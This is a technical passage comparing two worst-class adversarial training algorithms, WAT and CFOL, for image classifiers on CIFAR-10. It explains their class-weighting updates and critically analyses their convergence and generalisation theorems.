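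Group DRO has the same objective as worst-class adversarial training when the groups are the classes and the loss is adversarial. The two settings differ in why a group is weak. In Waterbirds, the weak group is rare and contradicts a shortcut that works for most of the data, whereas cats in CIFAR-10 are as common as every other class but are hard to defend. The adversarial loss also makes the game take more computation, since calculating every class risk exactly would mean running PGD on the whole training set each time the weights change.

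## How do the two main algorithms train a network?

An ordinary training step on CIFAR-10 attacks a batch of 128 images. Computing every class risk exactly before each step would require attacking all 50,000 training images, making training almost 400 times slower. Worst-class Adversarial Training (WAT), by Li and Liu, avoids this by updating the class weights once per epoch (one pass through the training data) and measuring the class losses on a small sample. Class Focused Online Learning (CFOL), by Pethick and colleagues, updates the class weights constantly but from a very rough estimate. The estimate adds almost no computation because it comes from images the network is already training on.

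### WAT step by step

Before training starts, Li and Liu set aside 300 of the 5,000 training images in each CIFAR-10 class. The network never trains on these 3,000 images, which form a validation set. The class adversary spreads its weight over $K+1$ options, which are the $K$ classes plus an option 0 that stands for the average over all classes. Every option starts with weight $1/(K+1)$, or 1/11 for CIFAR-10. Each epoch $t$ then goes as follows.

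1. Train the network on the other 47,000 images. Let $L_k^{\text{tr}}$ be the average TRADES loss of option $k$ on these images. The parameters move down the gradient of the weighted sum, with learning rate $\lambda$:

$$\theta_t=\theta_{t-1}-\lambda\sum_{k=0}^{K}w_{t,k}\,\nabla L_k^{\text{tr}}(\theta_{t-1}).$$

2. Attack the validation images and compute the TRADES loss of each option on them, $L_k^{\text{val}}(\theta_t)$.

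3. Set the weights for the next epoch by Hedge. The accumulated loss $G_k$ of option $k$ is the sum of its validation losses over all epochs so far, and its new weight $w_{t+1,k}$ is proportional to $\exp(\eta\,G_k)$.

After 100 epochs, WAT returns one of the networks it has passed through.

The formula in step 1, taken literally, describes a single gradient step on the whole training set. Li and Liu report a batch size of 128, so an epoch presumably has about 370 smaller steps that all use the same weights $w$. If the classes are equally large, the weighting amounts to multiplying the loss of every image from class $k$ by $Kw_k+w_0$.

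### Why validation losses set the weights

Zhi and colleagues describe robust overfitting, a known problem in which the adversarial loss on training images keeps falling late in training while the loss on test images drops at first and then climbs steeply. If training losses set the weights, a class whose images the network had memorised would have a low loss and so lose weight, even though new images from that class were still easy to attack. Validation losses avoid this because the network cannot memorise the validation images.

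Using a validation set makes the training set slightly smaller and adds some noise. The noise may matter more than one would expect, because WAT uses the same validation images in every epoch. If the 300 cats in the validation set are harder than cats in general, the measured loss on cats is too high every time, and Hedge adds up the errors. If the losses of individual images in a class have a standard deviation of 1, the average over 300 images will typically be off by about 0.06. Over 100 epochs with a step size of 0.1, an overestimate of that size multiplies the class's weight by 1.8. On CIFAR-100, where Li and Liu hold out only 30 images per class, the typical error is 0.18 and the factor is about 6. The learner would counteract some of this by working harder on the overweighted class, but much of the weighting on CIFAR-100 could still be due to chance.

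### What the extra option does

Li and Liu add the average loss as option 0 so that ordinary adversarial training is one of the available choices. This leaves the objective unchanged, because the average of the class risks cannot exceed the largest one. It also adds a little weight to every class, since the total weight on class $k$ becomes $w_k+w_0/K$.

In practice this added weight is tiny. The accumulated loss of option 0 is the mean of the accumulated losses of the classes, and the exponential function is convex, so

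$$\exp(\eta\,G_0)\ \le\ \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp(\eta\,G_k).$$

Dividing by the total gives $w_0\le 1/(K+1)$, so option 0 never gets more than its starting weight, and its weight shrinks as the differences between classes grow. With ten classes, the minimum share it guarantees each class is at most 0.9% of the total. This is too small to prevent the weights from concentrating on one class, so WAT relies mainly on the step size to do that.

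### How far the weights can move

The ratio of any two options' weights is the exponential of $\eta$ times the difference in their accumulated losses. If one class has a loss 0.3 higher than another for 100 epochs, their accumulated losses differ by 30. With $\eta=0.1$, the ratio of their weights is $e^3$, or about 20 to 1.

The next table gives this ratio for four of the step sizes Li and Liu tried. The last column assumes that the other nine classes all have the same loss, and includes the small contribution from option 0.

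| Step size $\eta$ | Ratio after 10 epochs | Ratio after 100 epochs | Hard class's share of the weight after 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.03 | 1.35 | 13% |
| 0.05 | 1.16 | 4.5 | 31% |
| 0.1 | 1.35 | 20 | 66% |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 3.3 million | almost 100% |

At the larger step sizes, a real gap would probably not last that long, because the learner would train almost entirely on the hard class and that class's loss would fall. As its loss approached the others, the ratio would level off, but it would not go back down, because Hedge's weights depend on accumulated loss. This can make WAT slow to correct an early mistake. A class with a lead of 30 in accumulated loss, for example, would have to stay 0.1 below the others for 300 epochs to lose that lead, and training lasts only 100.

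Li and Liu use a step size of $\eta=0.1$ for their main CIFAR-10 results. As they raised it from 0.01 to 0.5, worst-class robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 22.6% to 31.1% and the average fell from 47.7% to 44.0%. So the step size is the main control over how much average accuracy is lost in WAT.

### Which network WAT returns

The output rule in the paper is

$$f^*=\arg\max_{k\in[K]}\ \min_{f\in\{f^1,\dots,f^T\}}L_k^{\text{val}}(f),$$

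and Li and Liu print it in the conference version too. The rule does not identify a network. It finds the lowest validation loss that any epoch achieved on each class, and then picks the class for which this lowest loss is largest. The answer is a class, such as "cat".

Trying to fix the rule by returning the network with the lowest loss on that class can go badly wrong, as in the following example with made-up losses.

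| | Cat | Dog | Ship | Worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 80 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Epoch 90 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| Epoch 100 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| Lowest over epochs | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.5 | |

The lowest losses are 1.2, 1.1 and 0.5, so the printed rule picks cats. The network from epoch 90 is best for cats, but it does so badly on dogs that it has the worst-protected class of all three networks.

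The sensible reading swaps the order of the two operations. For each epoch, take the largest class loss, and return the network for which this is smallest:

$$f^*=\arg\min_{f\in\{f^1,\dots,f^T\}}\ \max_{k\in[K]}L_k^{\text{val}}(f).$$

In the example, this version gives epoch 80. It is also the only one that matches the stated goal of making the worst class as strong as possible.

The choice of checkpoint can substantially change worst-class accuracy, even for a network trained without class weights. When Pethick and colleagues chose the epoch of an ordinary adversarial training run by worst-class instead of average validation accuracy, worst-class robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 23.5% to 28.6%. A fair comparison between WAT and another method therefore requires the same selection rule for both. Li and Liu report that they performed model selection for every method they compared.

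### CFOL step by step

CFOL adapts the algorithm of Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler, which puts a weight on every training example, by weighting classes instead. On CIFAR-10, the class adversary then learns ten weights instead of 50,000. CFOL keeps a score $s_k$ for each class, starting at zero, and a sampling distribution $p$, starting uniform. Each round $t$ has five steps.

1. Draw a class $y_t$ at random from $p_t$, and then draw one of its training images with equal probability.

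2. Attack the image with 7 steps of PGD, and update the network on the attacked image.

3. Let $\ell_t$ be 1 if the network misclassified the attacked image and 0 otherwise. Estimate the error rate of every class by

$$\hat r_{t,k}=\begin{cases}\ell_t/p_{t,k}&\text{if }k=y_t,\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

4. Update the scores and turn them into weights as in Hedge:

$$s_{t+1,k}=s_{t,k}+\eta\,\hat r_{t,k},\qquad q_{t+1,k}=\frac{\exp(s_{t+1,k})}{\sum_j\exp(s_{t+1,j})}.$$

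5. Mix in a uniform share $\gamma$ to get the next sampling distribution:

$$p_{t+1,k}=\frac{\gamma}{K}+(1-\gamma)\,q_{t+1,k}.$$

This is Exp3 with the classes as its options. In practice the network trains on batches of 128, and the class of each example in a batch is drawn independently from the same $p_t$.

The usage example in Pethick and colleagues' code, *Class focused online learning (CFOL)*, trains the network on cross-entropy but updates the class adversary using only whether each image was misclassified. Using two losses makes sense because gradient descent needs a smooth loss, while the theory of Exp3 requires payoffs between 0 and 1 and cross-entropy has no upper limit. The misclassification loss also ties the class adversary directly to robust accuracy, which is what people want to improve. However, the two players no longer have exactly opposite objectives. For example, a network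 can reduce cross-entropy on cats by becoming less confident in its wrong answers, without changing the class adversary's payoff.

### Why the estimate works

It may seem odd to record an error rate of zero for nine classes that nobody has looked at. The division by the sampling probability makes up for it. If $r_{t,k}$ is the true error rate of class $k$ on attacked training images, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat r_{t,k}]=p_{t,k}\cdot\frac{r_{t,k}}{p_{t,k}}+(1-p_{t,k})\cdot 0=r_{t,k}.$$

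For example, suppose CFOL samples a class 5% of the time and the class has an error rate of 80%. In 4% of rounds, the sampler draws this class and the network gets the image wrong, so the estimate is 1/0.05 = 20. In all other rounds, the estimate is 0. The average estimate is 0.04 × 20 = 0.8, which equals the class's error rate.

Without the division, a class would gain more just because CFOL drew it more often. If two classes both had an error rate of 50%, and CFOL drew one in 20% of rounds and the other in 5%, the first would gain 0.1 per round on average and the second 0.025. CFOL would then draw the first class even more often, widening the gap further.

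The estimate is very noisy, with a standard deviation of about 3.9 in the example with the 80% error rate. CFOL deals with this by taking a great many tiny steps.

### The sign of the update

Step 4 has a plus sign where Pethick and colleagues print a minus sign in their statement of Hedge, the CFOL box and the appendix. With the minus sign and $\gamma=1/2$, the share of cats on CIFAR-10 would fall towards 5%, half their share in ordinary training.

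The proof in the appendix only makes sense with a plus. It treats the errors as rewards and bounds

$$\sum_t\sum_k u_k\hat r_{t,k}-\sum_t\sum_k q_{t,k}\hat r_{t,k}$$

for any fixed weighting $u$. This is the regret of a player who wants large values. Suppose there were two classes with error rates stuck at 0.3 and 0.8. Under the printed rule, $q$ would move almost entirely to the class with 0.3, and the regret would grow by nearly 0.5 in every round. The example in the authors' repository does not settle the matter, because it passes a positive step size times the error to the sampler, which is compatible with either sign inside the sampler. But the proof makes it fairly safe to treat the minus as a misprint.

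### What the uniform share does

Without the uniform share, CFOL would sample directly from $q$. If the network did well on a class for a while, that class's probability could fall close to zero, and the sampler would almost never draw it. If the network's accuracy on that class then fell, the class adversary might not respond for a long time. When the sampler did draw the class again, the update would divide by a tiny probability and the class's score would jump.

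The uniform share keeps every class's probability at or above $\gamma/K$ and every estimate at or below $K/\gamma$. With ten classes and $\gamma=1/2$, these limits are 5% and 20, so a batch of 128 contains at least 6 images of each class on average. The uniform share also limits the hardest class's probability, since the other classes always keep their minimum.

| $\gamma$ | Smallest possible share, 10 classes | Largest possible share, 10 classes |
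|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 55% |
| 0.7 | 7% | 37% |
| 0.9 | 9% | 19% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

The learner trains on images drawn from $p$, so its expected loss is

$$\gamma\cdot\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}R_k(\theta)+(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=1}^{K}q_kR_k(\theta).$$

The first part is ordinary adversarial training. If the class adversary played perfectly, the second part would be $1-\gamma$ times the largest class risk. So with $\gamma=1/2$, CFOL is really minimising an equal mixture of the average and the worst-class risk. At $\gamma=1$ the class adversary has no influence and only ordinary training remains. (When some classes have more images than others, $\gamma=1$ gives class-balanced training instead. Pethick and colleagues also tried mixing in the actual class frequencies in that case.)

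In most uses of Exp3, $\gamma$ has to be small because uniform draws don't favor the best option. Here, uniform draws are useful because they train the network on the average loss. Pethick and colleagues set $\gamma = 1/2$ in most experiments.

In three runs at each setting, raising $\gamma$ from 0.5 to 0.9 increased average robust accuracy from 50.1% to 51.1% and lowered worst-class robust accuracy from 30.8% to 27.2%. The worst-class drop is in the expected direction, but the standard deviations between runs were 5.2 and 3.3 points, so the drop could easily be due to chance.

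### Why CFOL's step size is so small

Pethick and colleagues set $\eta=2\times10^{-6}$, which is 50,000 times smaller than the 0.1 that Li and Liu use. The two settings are actually much closer than they look. WAT makes 100 weight updates, so the step sizes add up to 10 over the whole run. CFOL trains for 200 epochs of roughly 50,000 images, and if each image counts as one round, the step sizes add up to 20. (The units differ, since WAT adds up TRADES losses and CFOL adds up error rates.)

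By this estimate, a class whose error rate stayed 0.3 above the others for the whole run would end with a learned weight $e^6\approx400$ times that of each other class. The uniform share would limit it to 54% of the samples.

The small steps average out the noise. If CFOL used a step size of 0.1, a single misclassified image from a class with a 5% share would multiply that class's weight by $e^2$, or more than 7. With the actual step size, the factor is 1.00004. For a class with a 10% share and a 50% error rate, the random errors over ten million rounds typically shift the final weight by 1.4%.

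Pethick and colleagues found that step sizes from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ all gave worst-class robust accuracy between 27% and 32%, and describe CFOL as reasonably robust to this choice. That seems fair for this range, given how much the runs vary. A much smaller step size would be a mistake. The usage example in the repository uses $10^{-7}$, which in a run of the same length gives a total of 1 instead of 20. This reduces the ratio from 400 to 1.35, which after mixing is close to ordinary training.

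Their theorem, however, calls for a larger step size than they use. They take this as a sign that the theorem's assumption about the network fails for some sequences of classes, and say they rely on the sampling being only mildly adversarial at first.

### Sampling or reweighting

WAT draws images from all classes equally and multiplies their losses by weights. CFOL changes how often each class appears. On average the two approaches give the same gradient, because

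$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\,\nabla R_k(\theta)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(Kp_k\big)\nabla R_k(\theta).$$

The left-hand side is the average gradient when classes appear with probabilities $p_k$, and the right-hand side is the average gradient when classes appear equally often and each loss is multiplied by $Kp_k$. CFOL therefore becomes a reweighting method if it draws classes uniformly, multiplies the network's loss by $Kp_k$, and divides by $1/K$ instead of $p_k$ in the estimate. Pethick and colleagues point out that this gives the same update as group DRO, the method of Sagawa and colleagues for protecting labelled groups.

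The batches look different, though. Suppose cats have reached the maximum share of 55%. With sampling, a batch of 128 contains about 70 cats. With reweighting, it contains about 13, each counted 5.5 times. The reweighted gradient is noisier because it depends heavily on those few images. By a standard formula for weighted averages, it is about as noisy as a gradient from 39 equally weighted images.

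Sampling has its own disadvantages. It repeats the hard images, which could lead the network to memorise them sooner. In 50,000 draws at a 55% share, each of the 5,000 cats appears 5.5 times on average, compared with 0.5 times for each image in a class with a 5% share. Sampling also affects batch normalisation, a component of ResNets that rescales internal signals using their mean and variance over the current batch. If over half of each training batch is cats, those statistics will not quite fit a test set with classes of equal size.

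The choice between reweighting and sampling seems to make little difference on CIFAR-10. Pethick and colleagues measured a worst-class robust accuracy of 31.0% and an average of 49.6% with reweighting, compared with 32.0% and 50.1% with sampling. The worst-class difference is well within the variation between runs. A practitioner could reasonably choose whichever is easier to add to the existing code.

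### The two methods compared

The table summarises the CIFAR-10 versions.

| | WAT | CFOL |
|---|---|---|
| Loss that trains the network | TRADES | Cross-entropy on attacked images |
| Signal that sets the weights | TRADES loss of every class | Whether the network misclassified each sampled image |
| Source of that signal | 3,000 held-out images | The images in the training batch |
| Weight updates | Once per epoch, 100 in total | With every batch, about 78,000 in total |
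| How the weights act | They multiply the losses | They set how often each class appears |
| Guaranteed share per class | Under 1%, and shrinking | 5% with $\gamma=1/2$ |
| Main settings to tune | $\eta$ | $\eta$ and $\gamma$ |

The amount of computation is not a good reason to prefer either algorithm. CFOL adds a calculation with ten numbers to a training step that already requires several passes through a large network. WAT attacks 3,000 validation images per epoch but 3,000 fewer training images, so it attacks as many images in total as ordinary training on all 50,000.

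The source of the signal is probably the more important difference. CFOL reacts quickly and draws on nearly all the data, but it measures errors on images the network is training on. If the network memorises the cat images, the class adversary will shift weight to other classes too early. WAT does not have this problem, but it reacts slowly and depends on a small, fixed set of held-out images. In practice CFOL also needs held-out images, which Pethick and colleagues use to decide when to stop training but not to set the weights.

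Zhang and colleagues object that WAT needs a separate validation set and works only with variants of TRADES. WAT does need the validation set, but the restriction to TRADES reflects the published experiments more than the method. The weight update needs only one number per class, which any adversarial loss can supply. CFOL is equally flexible, and one could train its network with TRADES without changing the sampler.

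Zhi and colleagues raise a more basic objection to this whole family of methods. They argue that setting the weights in one step and training the network in another does not ensure that the two steps work towards the same goal, so both the weights and the network may end up suboptimal. They also describe the weighting rules as heuristics with little theory behind them, which is hard to accept for Hedge and Exp3, since both have regret bounds. The first objection has some merit, because WAT's weights in the last epoch depend as much on the losses of the first epoch as on recent ones, and they are rarely the weights that would maximise the current network's risk. But without some other limit on the weights, maximising the current risk means putting all the weight on the worst class, which is the unstable rule that both methods were designed to avoid.

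## What do the theorems guarantee?

Li and Liu prove a convergence theorem for their algorithm, as do Pethick and colleagues for theirs. Li and Liu also prove two bounds on the error on new images. None of these results guarantees that the final network is robust on its weakest class. The convergence proofs do establish a useful result about the average over all the networks produced during training, but the theorems as published partly obscure it.

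### WAT's convergence theorem

Let $L_{t,k}$ be the validation loss of option $k$ after epoch $t$, where option 0 is again the average over all classes, and let $w_{t,k}$ be the weight of that option in epoch $t$. Li and Liu make two assumptions. All losses lie between 0 and 1, and for every class the average loss over the run is larger than the lowest loss by a factor of at least $1/(1-\eta)$, with $\eta\le\frac12$. Their theorem is then

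$$\max_{k}\ \min_{t}\ L_{t,k}\ \le\ \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{j=0}^{K}w_{t,j}L_{t,j}\ +\ \frac{\ln(K+1)}{\eta T}.$$

The proof starts from a variant of the Hedge bound that holds for every class $k$:

$$(1-\eta)\sum_{t=1}^{T}L_{t,k}\ \le\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{j=0}^{K}w_{t,j}L_{t,j}+\frac{\ln(K+1)}{\eta}.$$

Dividing by $T$ turns the left-hand side into $1-\eta$ times the average loss of class $k$. By the second assumption, this average is at least the class's lowest loss. The inequality holds for every class, so it holds for the class whose lowest loss is largest.

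Li and Liu take the variant from *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method* (Arora, Hazan and Kale, 2012), which proves it for a slightly different rule that multiplies a weight by $1+\eta L$, where WAT multiplies it by $\exp(\eta L)$. The usual proof gives the same inequality for Hedge if we replace Hoeffding's lemma with the bound $\exp(\eta x)\le1+(e^{\eta}-1)x$, which holds for $x$ between 0 and 1.

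### Each class can have its own best epoch

The problem is the left-hand side. The minimum over epochs sits inside the maximum over classes, so the theorem compares cats at their best epoch with dogs at theirs, and these can be different networks. Suppose training lasts two epochs and produces these losses:

| | Cat | Dog | Worst class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Epoch 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
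| Lowest over epochs | 0 | 0 | |

The left-hand side of the theorem, $\max_k\min_tL_{t,k}$, is 0 here, even though each network fails completely on one class. Li and Liu describe the theorem as a bound on "the worst-class cost of the best classifier", but that quantity is $\min_t\max_kL_{t,k}$, which is 1 here. It is never smaller than the left-hand side and can be much larger, so an upper bound on the left-hand side doesn't give an upper bound on it.

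The right-hand side is too small to cover the difference. If training alternated between these two networks for 1,000 epochs with $\eta=0.1$, the right-hand side would be about 0.50, but every network would have a worst-class loss of 1. Both assumptions hold in this example.

The same argument proves something better if one leaves out the minimum. By the standard Hedge bound,

$$\max_k\ \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}L_{t,k}\ \le\ \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{j=0}^{K}w_{t,j}L_{t,j}+\frac{\ln(K+1)}{\eta T}+\frac{\eta}{8}.$$

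This bounds the worst-class loss of the random mixture of all $T$ networks. In the alternating example, the bound correctly reflects the mixture's loss of 0.5 on both classes. The bound also implies Li and Liu's theorem, up to the extra $\eta/8$, because a minimum is never above an average, and it doesn't need the second assumption.

However, the mixture gives the barely trained network from epoch 1 the same share as the network from epoch 100.

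Arora and colleagues analyze zero-sum games in which one player updates weights multiplicatively and the other responds perfectly. They show that the weights from some single round are close to optimal for the first player, while the guarantee for the second player covers only a mixture of all its responses. In WAT the class adversary holds the weights, so even with perfect responses the proof would guarantee one good set of class weights but no single good network.

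### The added term and the learner's own loss

For Li and Liu's main CIFAR-10 settings (11 options, 100 epochs and $\eta=0.1$), the added term is $\ln(11)/10\approx0.24$, which is large for losses that cannot exceed 1. The table shows how the term depends on the step size.

| Step size $\eta$ | Added term in WAT's theorem | Required ratio of average to lowest loss | Added term in the version for averages |
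|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.40 | 1.01 | 2.40 |
| 0.05 | 0.48 | 1.05 | 0.49 |
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 1.11 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 2.00 | 0.11 |

Li and Liu remark that a larger $\eta$ makes their bound tighter. But it also makes the second assumption harder to meet. With $\eta=0.5$, every class's average loss must be at least twice its lowest loss. That is plausible for automobiles, whose loss should fall a lot during training, but less plausible for a class on which the network makes little progress.

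The assumption that losses lie between 0 and 1 fails for the TRADES loss that WAT uses. For example, a network that gives ten classes equal probability has a cross-entropy of 2.3. This is probably the least serious flaw, since one could cap the losses. If they lie between 0 and $B$, the last term in the version for averages becomes $\eta B^2/8$. With $B=5$ and $\eta=0.1$, the two added terms total 0.55, which is 11% of the range of losses. For losses between 0 and 1, they total 0.25, or 25% of the range.

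A bigger limitation is that the theorem doesn't bound the learner's own weighted loss, which appears on the right-hand side. A network that learned nothing and had a loss of 1 on every class in every epoch would still satisfy the bound for averages.

Closing this hole takes an assumption about the learner, such as the solver of Chen and colleagues, whose weighted loss is always within a factor $\alpha$ of the best possible. Besides the bound with an error of order $1/\sqrt T$, they prove that for any step size

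$$\max_k\ \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}L_{t,k}\ \le\ \alpha(1+\eta)\,\tau+\frac{2\ln m}{\eta T},$$

where $m$ is the number of options and $\tau$ is the lowest worst-class loss that any single network can achieve. The error now shrinks like $1/T$, at the price of inflating $\tau$ by a factor of $1+\eta$. With WAT's settings the last term is 0.48, so 100 epochs are too few for this version to help much.

WAT's learner is also probably not such a solver. The weights and the theorem concern losses on the validation images, but the network trains on other images. Once it starts to memorise its training images, it could do badly on the validation set even if it minimised the weighted training loss perfectly.

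### CFOL's convergence theorem

Pethick and colleagues do assume that the learner has a mistake bound, a number $C$ such that, for any sequence of classes and of images from those classes, the network misclassifies at most $C$ attacked images in total over the $T$ rounds. They also require $C\ge K\ln K$, which for ten classes means only $C\ge23$.

Let $\hat R_k(\theta)$ be the error rate on the attacked training images of class $k$. Draw $n$ of the $T$ networks at random, with parameters $\theta_{t_1},\dots,\theta_{t_n}$. If $\gamma=\frac12$ and $\eta=\sqrt{\ln K/(4KC)}$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

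$$\max_k\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\hat R_k(\theta_{t_j})\ \le\ \frac{6C}{T}+\sqrt{\frac{4K\Lambda}{T}}+\frac{(1+2K)\Lambda}{3T}+\sqrt{\frac{2\Lambda}{n}}+\frac{2\Lambda}{3n},\qquad \Lambda=\ln\frac{2K}{\delta}.$$

This avoids WAT's problem with the order of maximum and minimum, because every class's error rate is an average over the same $n$ networks.

The term $6C/T$ comes from the regret of Exp3. The regret bound ensures that the estimated errors of any one class add up to little more than the class adversary's estimated gains. CFOL samples each class with probability at least half its learned weight $q_{t,k}$, so those gains are at most twice the number of mistakes, which is at most $2C$. Adding the regret and simplifying gives $6C$. The two terms with $T$ and $\Lambda$ account for possible differences between the estimated and true error rates, and the terms with $n$ account for the randomness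 of drawing $n$ networks out of $T$.

With ten classes and $\delta=0.05$, $\Lambda$ is about 6. Over CFOL's roughly ten million rounds, the terms with $T$ and $\Lambda$ add up to only 0.005. The terms with $n$ add up to 7.5 for a single network, which makes the bound useless because an error rate can't exceed 1. They drop below 1 at 20 networks and fall to 0.1 at about 1,300.

Pethick and colleagues argue that a small ensemble is enough because robust error is high anyway, so a large margin of error is tolerable. They also argue that a single network suffices in practice, which fairly describes their experiments but is not supported by the theorem.

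The ensemble also cannot simply take a majority vote. Voting works in boosting, and in the method of Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler, because the average error on each example is below one half. When the error is averaged over a class instead, it can be below one half even if every network fails on the same 40% of cats. The vote can be wrong on up to twice as many images as the average network, so for a class with 50% error, the bound allows the vote to be wrong on every image.

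### Is a mistake bound plausible?

For a perceptron on separable data, $C$ does not grow with the length of training, so $C/T$ tends to zero. The equivalent for CFOL would be a network that eventually stops misclassifying attacked training images, whatever order they come in.

Pethick and colleagues concede that in most settings $C$ is "some fraction of the number of iterations". If so, $6C/T$ stays constant as training continues. It exceeds 1 when the network misclassifies more than a sixth of the images it trains on, and average robust error on CIFAR-10 test images is about one half.

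The theorem is about training images, though, so test error is not quite the right comparison. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, cite a ResNet on CIFAR-10 with about 96% robust accuracy on training images and 47% on test images. For more recent methods that overfit less, *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) gives figures of around 80% and 60%. So training error can fall below a sixth, but mainly when the network has memorised the training images, and then a guarantee about those images has little bearing on new ones. The mistake bound also counts every mistake since the first round, so a network with 50% error in the first half of training and 4% in the second has made mistakes in 27% of rounds.

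The factor of 6 is loose. Before the last simplification, the proof gives $2C+2\sqrt{4KC\ln K}$, which is close to $2C$ when $C$ is in the millions.

| Share of training rounds with a mistake | Published bound, $6C/T$ | Bound before simplification |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 20% | 1.20 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 3.00 | 1.00 |

At a 50% error rate the sharper bound is still vacuous, but replacing the mistake bound with the network's actual error rate gives a useful one. Let $e$ be the share of training rounds with a mistake and $\bar a$ the average class error over the run. With $\gamma=\frac12$, half of CFOL's sampling is uniform and half follows the learned weights, so the error rate under the learned weights is $2e-\bar a$. Low regret means that the worst class's error, averaged over the run, cannot be much higher than this. If $e$ were 50% and $\bar a$ were 45%, the worst class would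 have an error of at most 55%, plus about 0.01 with the theorem's step size or about 0.12 with the smaller one that Pethick and colleagues use. This bound needs no assumption about the network, but like the version of WAT's theorem for averages, it only shows that the class adversary works as intended.

Pethick and colleagues recognise that their small step size is evidence against the mistake bound. If half of the ten million images led to mistakes, the theorem would give $\eta\approx10^{-4}$, about 50 times the value used in the experiments.

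### How much faster is it to weight classes?

Pethick and colleagues also use the theorem to argue that CFOL converges quickly. Their comparison is with linear classification of $N$ separable examples. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent takes on the order of $CN$ rounds to classify every training example correctly, because it may draw a given hard example only once in $N$ rounds. The method of Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler, which puts a weight on each example, takes about $C+N$. CFOL takes about $C+K$ to bring the worst class error below a fixed level. (All three ignore logarithms.)

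CFOL is solving an easier problem, because a low error rate for every class still allows mistakes on individual images, whereas the other two figures are for making none. With the same target and equally common classes, ordinary training would need far fewer than $CN$ rounds. An average error of at most $C/T$ means a worst-class error of at most $KC/T$, so about $KC$ rounds are enough. CFOL's theoretical advantage over ordinary training is then at most a factor of about ten on CIFAR-10 and a hundred on CIFAR-100.

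The gap between $C+K$ and $C+N$ may not matter much either. If $C$ is five million, replacing $K=10$ with $N=50{,}000$ increases the sum by only 1%. A more convincing reason to weight classes rather than images is that ten error rates are easier to estimate than 50,000. Ten million uniform draws would include each class a million times on average, but each image only 200 times.

### From training images to new images

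Neither convergence theorem covers images outside the sets that the algorithms use. Li and Liu therefore add a generalisation bound. It relies on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of functions can match random signs. For a sample $S$ of $n$ images and a family $\mathcal H$ of functions,

$$\mathfrak R_S(\mathcal H)=\frac1n\,\mathbb E_\sigma\Big[\sup_{h\in\mathcal H}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i\,h(z_i)\Big],$$

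where $z_i$ is the $i$-th image with its label and each $\sigma_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. A family that can match any pattern of signs can also memorise its training data, so its training error is a poor guide to its error on new data.

Let $S_k$ be the sample from class $k$, with $|S|/K$ images, and let $\mathcal H$ contain the adversarial loss of every network under consideration. If losses lie between 0 and $B$, Li and Liu state that with probability at least $1-\delta$, for all networks at once,

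$$\max_kR_k(\theta)\ \le\ \max_k\hat R_k(\theta)+2B\max_k\mathfrak R_{S_k}(\mathcal H)+3B\sqrt{\frac{K\ln(2/\delta)}{2|S|}}.$$

Here $\hat R_k$ is the average adversarial loss on $S_k$. The proof applies a bound from Yin and colleagues to each class separately and takes the maximum on both sides.

The last term is $\sqrt K$ times as large as in the bound for the average risk, because each class has only $1/K$ of the data. With WAT's 47,000 training images on CIFAR-10, $B=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the term is 0.019 for the average and 0.059 for the worst class. For CIFAR-100, with 470 training images per class, the worst-class term is 0.19.

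There is a gap in this proof. The bound for each class fails with probability up to $\delta$, and bounding the maximum requires all $K$ bounds to hold at once. A union bound guarantees this only with probability $1-K\delta$, which is 50% for ten classes and $\delta=0.05$. With a hundred classes it guarantees nothing. Replacing $\delta$ with $\delta/K$ throughout fixes the proof and raises the last term from 0.059 to 0.076 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.19 to 0.28 on CIFAR-100. Pethick and colleagues include a union bound over classes in their proof. If the same class were the weakest for every possible network, its bound alone would be enough. That is nearly true of cats after ordinary adversarial training, but worst-class training is meant to change which class is weakest.

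The Rademacher term matters far more than this slip, but Li and Liu do not estimate it for neural networks. In the example from Yin and colleagues, robust accuracy is 49 points lower on test images than on training images. The sampling term in the corresponding bound for average error is about 0.02, so the Rademacher term would have to be around 0.47 or more for the bound to hold. Yin and colleagues also prove that the Rademacher complexity of linear classifiers is never lower with an attacker than without one, and that it grows with the number of input dimensions unless the absolute values of the weights have a bounded sum. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020) calls the bounds then available "too loose and vacuous in many settings". *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* instead uses PAC-Bayesian theory to derive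 a worst-class bound.

Li and Liu's generalisation bounds hold for every network in the family, however it was trained, so they are mistaken in remarking that the bounds hold only for methods that optimise the worst-class risk and do not apply to earlier work. Worst-class training can make the right-hand side smaller by lowering $\max_k\hat R_k$, but a TRADES network satisfies the same bounds. WAT's convergence theorem does not guarantee this reduction, since it bounds neither the training loss nor the worst-class loss of any one network.

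For linear classifiers, Li and Liu replace the Rademacher term with explicit quantities. Their bound on worst-class robust error begins with

$$\frac{K}{|S|}\sum_{i=1}^{|S|}E_i,$$

where $E_i$ is 1 if the classifier fails on image $i$, or comes within a margin of failing, under the worst perturbation. This is $K$ times the average error. With ten classes it passes 1 once the average reaches 10%, and minimising it means minimising the average, which is exactly what worst-class training tries to avoid. The loss of precision comes from one step near the end of the proof, which replaces a sum over one class by a sum over the whole data set. Stopping before that step would keep the largest class error in the bound.

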